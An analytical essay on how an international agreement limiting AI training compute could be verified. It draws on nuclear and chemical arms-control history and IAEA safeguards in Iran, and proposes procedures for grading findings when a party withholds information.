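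Satellites could verify SALT I partly because the negotiators chose limits that suited the evidence. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, and both take a long time to build. Satellite photos can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so SALT I left warheads unlimited, and the United States and the Soviet Union then added thousands of them. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number of large data centres, which outsiders can count more easily than training runs. This would leave a similar loophole, because developers could use better chips and algorithms to get more out of each permitted site.

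SALT I also banned interference with the other side's satellites and any deliberate concealment that impeded verification. A party didn't have to disclose its silos, but it couldn't hide them, and the Soviet Union objected when American crews put weather shelters over silos during construction. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found ten such non-interference clauses in a database covering 33 treaties, all in bilateral agreements. They seem to have missed at least one, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe contains a similar clause and had 22 original parties. An AI agreement with many members could therefore include one.

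### From compulsory to optional telemetry

The next dispute was about telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Analysts can use them to work out how much a missile carries and how many warheads it releases. SALT II, signed in 1979, let each side encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data it was supposed to leave open, but could not prove that a particular signal mattered without revealing what it could intercept.

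START I, signed in 1991, settled the matter by requiring disclosure. Each side had to broadcast the telemetry from every flight test unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and hand over the tapes and the data needed to interpret them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains.

New START, the 2010 successor, made most of this optional again. Each year the parties agreed how many of the previous year's launches to share data on, up to five each, and the launching side chose which ones. A treaty annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense allowed it to use "any method of denying access" to the signal from any launch it didn't plan to share. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) records that each side provided data on one launch from 2011 in the first exchange.

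The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, predicted that Russia would share data from its ageing missiles but keep the tests of new ones secret. The criticism is fair, and it is another reason to let the recipient choose which records it sees.

Telemetry mattered less under New START than under the earlier treaties. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so the parties needed to know what each type could carry. New START counted the warheads on the missiles themselves. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened it. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could therefore check that the other was keeping to the warhead limit, even if the other withheld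 most of its telemetry and the design of its warheads.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* suggested that each side might be more confident after the Cold War that the other intended to comply. Drafters should be wary of loosening a disclosure rule for that reason, since the confidence may disappear while the treaty is still in force.

### What Washington lost after 2023

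Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The State Department then told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year, although it saw no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

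The United States could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Compliance with the warhead limit, which depended most on inspections, was therefore the most uncertain. The substitute evidence could rule out a huge violation but not a small one. That may be tolerable when each side already has over a thousand warheads, but it would be less tolerable under an AI agreement if a single hidden training run could produce a dangerous model.

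New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). That statement of intent doesn't limit any weapons.

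New START has lapsed, so neither the United States nor Russia now has a treaty limit on its long-range nuclear forces or a duty under that treaty to declare them. Their promises under it not to interfere with satellites or conceal missiles lapsed too. Drafters of an AI agreement could make such promises outlast its other terms, because a party needs its own means of observation most when the other side stops reporting.

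Other governments are also disclosing less. President Emmanuel Macron said in March that France would stop publishing the size of its nuclear arsenal, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. France had published the figure voluntarily, so it could stop at any time.

### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, so the accused state can't block it alone. Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their draft AI treaty on this procedure, but their consensus rule removes much of the original's strength.

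The inspected state may protect its secrets through managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking for banned substances or their traces. For instance, if inspectors swab a reactor in a pesticide factory, their software can compare the sample only with a list of weapons chemicals, so the factory's recipe stays secret.

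In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that the places and objects it shields are unrelated to the suspected violation. If it gives less than full access, it must try to offer another way to clarify the concern. The inspectors then report how much access and cooperation they received. The host can therefore legitimately protect a secret, but readers of the report can see whether it also tried to address the concern.

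Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty used neutron detectors to tell types of missile apart without opening them, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A permitted missile with one warhead gave off a different pattern of neutrons from a banned one with three. The paper argues that AI verification has no comparable physical measurement for detecting a harmful model before it does damage. That is true of a model's capabilities, but power use and network traffic can be measured, so the comparison works better for limits on computation.

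No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that such inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. This may fit Syria, which Russia protected, but it doesn't explain why nobody has challenged a state without one. A request is also a public accusation, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious and may face an inspection in return.

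The lack of requests for challenge inspections could also mean that the threat of one deters violations, though nobody can tell how much. Because there have been no requests, the evidence for managed access in these inspections comes from rehearsals. Britain, for example, held practice inspections at its own sensitive sites before the convention was finished. These showed that a cooperative host could protect its secrets and still satisfy inspectors, but they couldn't show how a host hiding a violation would behave.

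Routine inspections have a much better record. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 under New START, which gave each side a yearly quota, and a visit implied no suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose another way to avoid accusations, which is to have anomalies in the data trigger inspections automatically. For example, inspectors would visit a cluster if its power use and chip records differed by more than an agreed margin. A rival might try to cause anomalies to get its inspectors in, so such an agreement should combine the trigger with managed access.

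### Outside evidence about AI computing

The same approach is possible for AI, but most of the evidence covers only part of what a verifier needs:

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and roughly how hard they work | Small or disguised sites; what the chips compute | In use, but little tested against concealment |
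| Chip sales and inventories | How many chips a party could have | Smuggled chips; what the chips compute | Records exist; secure tracking of chips needs research |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Any cluster without monitors | Needs development, though simple limits are close |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation the staff know about, even at a hidden site | Secrets kept by small or loyal teams | Ready, with unknown effectiveness |
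| Inspections | Chip counts, wiring and tampering | Undeclared sites; what the chips compute | Ready, if the host gives access |

**Satellite and power data.** Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis produced the estimate that outsiders can usually find an unhidden data centre with 10,000 advanced chips. It suggests that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish how small a site must be for outsiders to miss it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Power readings can mislead verifiers because a state may disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and Thiergart think the readings would be more useful if the operator temporarily let the verifier see the code for some jobs, so that the verifier could learn what training looks like on that cluster.

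**Chip sales and inventories.** Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a state can split its work among many sites. Inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Later chips could report their own location. A server sends the chip a question and times the signed reply. Signals travel at most 300 km in a millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 km away. This reveals the chip's region but not its address. But someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could reply from elsewhere.

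**Network monitoring.** The simplest version limits how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The group can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it can't train efficiently with other groups. An outside link of one megabyte a second could carry more than 100 long text answers every second. But a large training run across several groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes and would take over two days to send, and training needs thousands of such exchanges. A group of 128 of the chips in the earlier example, working alone, would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

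This limit suits a military cluster because the verifier needs access to the cables but not the code. However, developers are getting better at compressing updates and exchanging them less often, so the parties would have to review the limit regularly. The armed forces could not accept the limit on a cluster they want to use for training.

**Whistleblowers.** Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. If 200 people know of a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because the same pressures can keep many people quiet at once. Fear and loyalty silenced nearly everyone at Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons network, which employed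 tens of thousands of people and had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected.

**Inspections.** According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Inspectors with the right expertise will also be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

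### How an attestation would work

To check what the chips computed without seeing it, a verifier needs a tool that releases only the answer. An attestation is a cryptographically signed record of what a chip or system did. For a limit on training runs, it could work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that it is running approved monitoring software.
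3. During a job, the software counts the operations. It also takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model at the start and another at the end.
4. The chip signs the count and the fingerprints, and the operator sends them to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, links the jobs that belong to the same run, and adds up their operations.

The fingerprints let a verifier detect, without seeing the model, when a developer has split one training run into several jobs that each stay under a compute cap. Suppose a developer reports three jobs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each well under a cap of 10²⁵. If the model at the end of the first job has the same fingerprint as the model at the start of the second, and likewise for the second and third, the jobs are one run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which breaks the cap. A developer could evade this check by altering the model slightly between jobs, so every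 job must start either from a model whose fingerprint is already on record or from an agreed random starting point.

Nvidia's H100 chips can already run code in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as the most relevant current hardware for verification, but says attestation still needs research and development before governments could rely on it. Running jobs in the sealed area can also slow training substantially, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

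Security is a bigger problem than speed. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report repeats the warning. A state that has the chips in its own buildings has time to take them apart and look for the key. China would also have to trust that an American manufacturer had not put a back door in the chips, and the United States would have to trust that China had not tampered with them.

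An attestation shows that particular software ran, but not that the software enforced the right rule, as *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out in a discussion of research data. If the program counts operations wrongly, the chip will sign the wrong number. Both sides therefore need to examine the monitoring program before they agree to rely on it.

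### Re-running work in a cluster both sides trust

A second method avoids relying on the AI chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They think this could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, gives a more detailed design:

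1. Devices called network taps copy the data moving in and out of the AI servers. The operator stores the copies, and the verifier receives only their fingerprints.
2. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random.
3. The operator puts the matching records into a sealed computing environment inside its own facility. The environment checks that they still have the same fingerprints.
4. The environment repeats that piece of the work and compares the result with the record.
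5. It releases an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand, such as "matches the declared job", and someone wipes its memory.

Once the verifier has a record's fingerprint, the operator can't change that record unnoticed, and the operator can't know in advance which records the verifier will pick. The confidential data never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. Each side runs the checks that protect it on processors it made itself, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

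Once the sampled records have confirmed the declared jobs, the verifier can use compute accounting, as described earlier, for the time that remains unexplained.

Random sampling can keep the work small. To hide a forbidden run that takes 29 days, an operator has to falsify the records for about 8% of a year. If every falsified record fails the check, a random sample of 56 records has a 99% chance of including at least one, since

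1 − 0.92⁵⁶ ≈ 0.99.

Honest records will sometimes fail checks too. AI chips doing the same calculation twice can produce slightly different results, and *OVIG* (2026) notes that exact repetition is hard in training systems built for speed. If one honest record in 1,000 failed, checking 56 records at each of 100 clusters would produce five or six false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to measure these errors in advance and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Without these steps, a cheating party could blame every failed check on a faulty component.

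Cankaya published the design as a draft to invite criticism. It needs guards, cameras and regular inspections of the wiring. He aims for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that it works against a hostile state.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing why. To prove that a run stayed under a cap, it would proceed roughly as follows:

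1. The developer gives the verifier fingerprints of the training data, the starting model and the finished model.
2. Both sides agree on a program that checks a training record. The program confirms that each step follows from the one before, counts the operations, and rejects any record that exceeds the cap.
3. The developer applies the program to its secret record and turns every step into equations. If the record is false, some of the equations don't hold.
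4. The verifier tests the equations with random challenges. The developer's answers are mixed with random numbers, so they show whether the equations hold but not what is in them.

If each challenge has an even chance of exposing a false record, a false record will pass 20 independent challenges about once in a million attempts. The verifier learns that the record satisfies the rule but nothing else about its contents.

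The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and difficult to deploy for training large models. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, the example cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years to prove a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it can complete in about three days. Proving only a random sample of steps would greatly reduce the computation. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a backup plan in case they become practical.

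*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier theoretical limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that consults an outside source, even when nothing has to stay secret. These limits may matter more for checking the work of AI agents than for counting operations in training.

Verifying a non-numerical commitment, such as a promise to run a safety test, may require someone to read documents. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads a company's files inside a sealed chip and releases only signed yes-or-no answers. The system distinguished compliant from non-compliant code in tests, but one version sends some of the data to an outside AI company. That would be unacceptable for a state's secrets, particularly if the AI company belonged to a rival.

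### Does the technology make withholding harmless?

Other evidence may eventually come close to replacing withheld information about the contents of a run. If a verifier can confirm the size of a run without seeing the model, data or code, the developer can keep all three secret without weakening the check. But each of these methods requires a cluster that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues treat confirming the declared work and finding hidden data centres as separate tasks, and attestation helps only with the first. A party that may keep whole clusters secret can attest perfectly to its work on the others and do its forbidden work on the secret ones, where the agreement is weakest.

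The technology can also reveal secrets. Even when all the data and models are sealed, the timing of jobs and the power they draw can expose a research strategy, according to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*. Daley's feedback loop starts from this danger. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this doesn't show the same approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

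Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the verifier may choose the questions. Suppose a run is capped at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has agreed to prove whether it stayed below any number the verifier names. The verifier asks about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then about the midpoint of the remaining range, and so on. After ten answers, it knows the size of the run to within about 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the cap. Drafters should therefore write the one permitted question into the agreement.

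The parties should also agree on a fixed reporting schedule. If a developer sends an attestation whenever it finishes a run, a rival can count its runs and see when they end. If every state instead reports once a week that all its runs are below the cap, whether or not it has trained anything, the report reveals little besides compliance. A monthly report would hide the timing of runs better but might arrive after a forbidden run had finished.

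Even under these rules, a network tap reveals that the cluster exists, just as a flag on an omitted cluster does. A state that wants to conceal the site will therefore refuse the tap, even though it would have protected the site's contents.

Most of these tools are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about an early agreement because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. But a secretive state would then have to give the most access in the first years, the opposite of what it wants.

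Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommended building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments were willing. A right to withhold information could be introduced the same way. At first, a party could keep a run's contents secret only on clusters where it accepts inspectors, cameras and a limit on outside connections. It could drop the connection limit at a cluster once both sides had tested a device there for confirming a run's size.

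## Stating a finding and responding when information stays missing

Some parties will turn down every substitute a verifier offers, and the verifier still has to report something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handles this by drawing narrower conclusions about countries that give it less access. Since 2021, Iran has made this practice much harder to maintain.

### Two levels of access

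Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, explains that Article III requires each of these states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants, and install cameras and seals.

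Such an agreement applies to all nuclear material used for peaceful purposes on a state's territory, but inspectors mostly visit places where the state has declared material. Baker found that this system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although none of the weapons programmes involved produced a weapon.

Iraq's hidden programme led the agency to draw up the Additional Protocol, which it approved in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol also declares related sites that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit these and other places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The host may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but it can't use this to stop the agency from checking for undeclared activities. Baker knows of no major failure where both the comprehensive agreement and the protocol applied. That is encouraging,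 though he couldn't know of a violation that nobody has discovered.

States can choose whether to join the protocol, and they may also send the agency more information than is required. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a scheme through which states volunteer extra trade data or report monthly instead of yearly. The agency then compares what the state reported, what inspectors collected, and what the agency learned from open sources and other governments. Voluntary information is useful here because the agency can check it against a compulsory declaration.

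### Fitting the conclusion to the access

The stronger of the agency's two main conclusions is that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency draws this conclusion when it finds no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared facility or kept anything undeclared, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The weaker conclusion covers only declared material.

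The Egyptian outlet Elbalad News summarised the agency's conclusions for 2025. The table groups all 190 states where the agency applied safeguards that year:

| Access the state gives | Conclusion for 2025 | States |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation finished | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation under way | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 63 |
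| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 32 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an old exemption for small quantities | None | 11 |
| Iran | None for the material at several facilities | 1 |
| Voluntary offer by a recognised nuclear-weapon state | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows | 5 |
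| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |

The 63 states in the second row have accepted the same rules as the 75 above them. Those rules give the agency the access it needs to reach the stronger conclusion, but the 63 get the weaker one because the agency hasn't finished checking whether they have anything undeclared. The number of states with the stronger conclusion was also 75 in 2024, according to the IAEA.

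The 11 states in the fourth row have little or no nuclear material, and an old version of their agreements excuses them from most reporting and inspection. The agency draws no conclusion about them because it sees too little to support one, not because it suspects them of anything in particular. It asks them to adopt a revised version of the agreement, as Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia did in 2025.

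The United States and China, the most likely parties to a major AI agreement, are two of the five states that offer facilities voluntarily. The agency's conclusion about them is therefore narrow, covering selected facilities and allowing for material that the state has taken out of safeguards. An AI agreement that let each party choose which clusters to open could support a similarly narrow finding.

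### How Iran withdrew access

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally, so it could stop without leaving a treaty, and it stopped in February 2006. It resumed in January 2016 under a deal made the previous year, in which it limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal also rewarded openness. The Security Council asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to report as soon as it could conclude that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful activities (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Some of the remaining restrictions would then have ended early.

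The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the protocol. Since then it has sent no updated declarations under the protocol and allowed no short-notice visits, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors have also had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges.

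As a result, the agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge about the centrifuges. A count stays valid only while someone tracks additions and removals. Suppose inspectors count 10,000 AI chips and then can no longer monitor a factory that can make 500 a month. A year later the owner could have anything from 10,000 to 16,000, and recounting the original chips would not narrow the range. The longer the gap lasts, the less reliable the old count becomes, and renewed access may not restore the lost knowledge.

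In the same month, Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires it to send the agency the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. An older rule required the design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency regards the modified rule as legally binding, whereas Iran had never ratified the protocol. The agency lost information in both cases, but the legal difference affected how it could object. It describes Iran's failure to provide early design information as contrary to the country's safeguards agreement, but when it objects that Iran stopped applying the protocol, it cites only resolutions of the Security Council and its own board.

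On 12 June 2025 the 35-government board of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two separate findings. It found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The board did not find that Iran had made a weapon or diverted material to one. In a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), supporters of the breach finding recalled that the board had deliberated for years before adopting it.

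Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but on 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution demanding reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

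### What the agency could no longer say

By its report of June 2026, the agency had lost the evidence for several statements:

| Statement the agency could not make | Missing evidence | Missing since |
|---|---|---|
| Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities | Declarations and visits under the protocol | February 2021 |
| Iran has a particular number of centrifuges | Access to the workshops | February 2021 |
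| Iran's enriched uranium has a particular size, composition and location | Reports from Iran and access to its enrichment plants | June 2025 |
| Iran has not diverted the declared material at the bombed sites | Reports from Iran and access to those sites | June 2025 |
| Iran has suspended enrichment, as the Security Council requires | Information about the four enrichment plants and access to them | June 2025 |

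The agency also could not verify whether Iran had suspended its heavy water work or its reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. It didn't know the exact location of one of the four enrichment plants, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to examine that plant in June 2025 but cancelled when the bombing began.

The agency could still give a dated estimate. It calculated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The agency believed that more than 200 kg remained at one site. The IAEA (2025) reported that it also continued to monitor Iran's facilities through commercial satellite images and open sources. The images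 showed vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

The position was much the same on 13 November 2026. The agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Iranian outlet Tabnak, which published the text of the report, correctly pointed out that this does not prove a diversion took place, and the agency had not claimed otherwise.

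### Why the access broke down

Iran blames its attackers. In a note carried by the news agency ILNA, its mission in Vienna argued that safeguards agreements contain no rules for wartime and that the attacks had created a situation nobody had planned for. The mission also blamed Britain, France and Germany for reviving UN sanctions, which in its view led to the November resolution and the end of the Cairo agreement. The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation".

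Iran also had a security reason for silence. A truthful report on the location of its uranium would have given Israel and the United States a list of targets. This is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control.

But the war can't explain everything. The failures behind the board's finding of a breach began in 2019, and Iran ended the protocol more than four years before the bombing began. The danger to inspectors also varied by site. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that by February 2026, Iran had allowed at least one visit to every facility that the attacks had spared. Iran reported attacks on the site of its Bushehr power plant in March and April, yet it admitted inspectors there in June. Britain, France, Germany and the United States concluded that Iran allows visits when they serve its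 interests (the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). These four governments are hardly neutral, and Bushehr is less sensitive than the enrichment plants, but the pattern fits their argument.

Iran's freedom to withdraw voluntary access therefore explains the first two rows of the table. The other three rows concern duties that bound Iran throughout, so they are evidence more about war and defiance than about voluntary clauses. But the earlier loss of the centrifuge count made the later loss of track of the uranium more dangerous, because nobody can estimate well how quickly Iran could enrich the missing uranium at a hidden plant without knowing how many centrifuges it has.

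Ratifying the protocol probably would not have prevented the loss in 2021, since Iran dropped the rule on new facilities in the same month even though that rule was binding. But a binding protocol would have made the withdrawal a clear breach from the first day, and the board might have responded sooner.

### A procedure for missing information

The agency's practice can be turned into a procedure for an AI agreement, with some changes:

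1. **Publish what the verifier asked for and what the party refused.** The record should give the date of each request, the commitment it concerned and the party's reason for refusing. The agency's June report does this with its letters to Iran. The agency marked the report as restricted, and the board released it six days later. If an item is itself secret, the verifier can publish only its category.
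2. **Grade the finding.** The verifier grades each commitment separately, using terms that the parties defined before they signed.
3. **Ask for clarification.** A question about a particular fact is harder to brush aside than a general demand for openness. After seeing the vehicles at Isfahan, the agency asked to check those tunnels.
4. **Offer a substitute.** When Iran would not let inspectors examine the design of the new Isfahan plant on the spot, the agency offered to do it elsewhere, for instance at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran.
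5. **Set a deadline and state what will follow.** In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had occurred. That is a fair warning, because it threatens only an accurate finding.
6. **Suspend matching benefits or disclosures.** The response should concern the same kind of information that the party refused, and it should end when the party supplies the information or an acceptable substitute.

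For the second step, three grades are enough to describe how well the evidence supports compliance:

| Grade | When the verifier may use it | Closest IAEA conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance confirmed | The evidence covers every place where the party could break the commitment, at the detection rate the parties agreed | All material remained in peaceful activities |
| No violation found in what was seen | The evidence covers only some of those places and shows nothing wrong there | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
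| Unable to conclude | The verifier has too little evidence, or has lost track of what it once knew | None |

A verifier with positive evidence of a violation should report it. A party that fails to answer questions it has a duty to answer commits a separate breach, as the board found in 2025.

The agency's timetable is far too slow for AI. Iran's agreement requires a report on damaged facilities "without delay" but sets no date. By November 2026 the inspectors had not seen the uranium for 17 months, long enough for the example cluster of 10,000 chips to reach its computation cap 17 times. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore set their deadlines in days.

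The parties should also settle who issues the finding. Krawec thinks full lists of data-centre hardware are unlikely to be available soon because no central body exists to demand them. Two governments that can't agree on such a body could still keep a joint record of requests and answers. Each would then grade the evidence itself, but both would work from the same record.

Responses to missing information need care because the refusing party may withdraw the access the verifier still has. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on the day of the board's resolution. On 9 September 2026, the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any sanctions there, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security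 Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Two months later, the agency was asking Iran for "incremental steps". If the agreement already included a suspension, imposing it would not require a vote that an ally of the refusing state could block.

### The finding on State A

States A and B, from the earlier example, have agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose they have since tightened their agreement, so that each must state how many clusters it withholds for national security and must help settle any question about those clusters by other means. A joint inspectorate issues the findings.

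A declares 100 clusters and says it is withholding 15 more. The inspectorate has accounted for the chips' time at all 100 declared clusters between January and June. For ten of the withheld clusters, A offers attestations, signed records that show the size of a run but not its contents. The inspectorate accepts the hardware as secure and finds no forbidden run. For the other five, A refuses attestation and cites national security.

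The inspectorate could defend this finding:

> The inspectorate asked State A for evidence about 115 clusters for the period from January to June. A provided full records for 100 and attestations for ten, and refused attestation for the other five, citing national security. The inspectorate found no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP at the 110 clusters for which it has evidence. It cannot conclude whether A carried out such a run at the other five. It therefore does not confirm that A complied with the cap, and it has no evidence that A broke it. This finding does not cover any cluster that A may have left out of its total of 115.

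The last sentence would be necessary even if A had offered attestation for all 15, because the inspectorate would also have to match A's clusters with chip sales and other outside evidence to confirm compliance. The nuclear agency similarly looks for undeclared material before it draws its stronger conclusion.

The inspectorate next asks A how many chips the five clusters contain and gives it seven days to answer. This number is less sensitive than the clusters' locations, and the urgency depends on it. Working together, the five clusters would need about 58 days to reach the cap if each has 1,000 chips, the smallest number the agreement covers, but less than six days if each has 10,000.

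At the same time, it offers a substitute. An expert from a third country, whom both sides trust, would visit the five clusters and check that slow connections separate the chips there into small groups, as in the network limit described earlier. The expert would tell the inspectorate only whether each cluster passed, without giving its location or purpose. A has 14 days to accept this or propose something equally informative.

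If A accepts and the clusters pass, the inspectorate can give them a better grade from that day on. The grade for January to June stays the same, because a slow connection in July is no evidence about a run in March. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes establish what happened in the past because uranium leaves traces they can find years later, but a finished run leaves no comparable trace on idle chips. To improve the earlier grade, A would have to produce records from those months, and the inspectorate would need a way to tell that nobody had altered them.

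If A refuses again or lets the deadline pass, the inspectorate still can't conclude that A broke the cap, but it can report that A failed in its duty to help settle the question. B may then suspend attestation for five of its own withheld clusters, and A may not withhold any new ones until it resolves the matter. Inspections of the declared clusters continue on both sides, because if B stopped those too to punish A, it would be unable to check 100 more sites.

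None of this would stop a six-day run. To protect against one that fast, the parties have to limit the chips at withheld clusters in advance or require a connection limit there from the start.

### Two ways to get the finding wrong

If inspectors check 110 of A's 115 clusters and find no violation, an official in State B who wants good news might announce that inspecting 96% of the clusters has shown that A complies. That conclusion is too strong, because A chose which five clusters to leave out. Suppose that one state in ten would cheat, and would do so at the clusters it left out, where outside monitoring catches 10% of violations. Of 1,000 states, 100 would cheat and 90 of those would escape notice, while 900 would comply. A report of "no violation found" therefore lowers the chance that a state has cheated only from 10% to 90 in 990, or 9.1%.

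The inspections still made cheating at the other 110 clusters riskier for A, but they provide almost no evidence about the five. To prevent this mistake, the agreement could forbid the parties from quoting the first half of a finding without the second.

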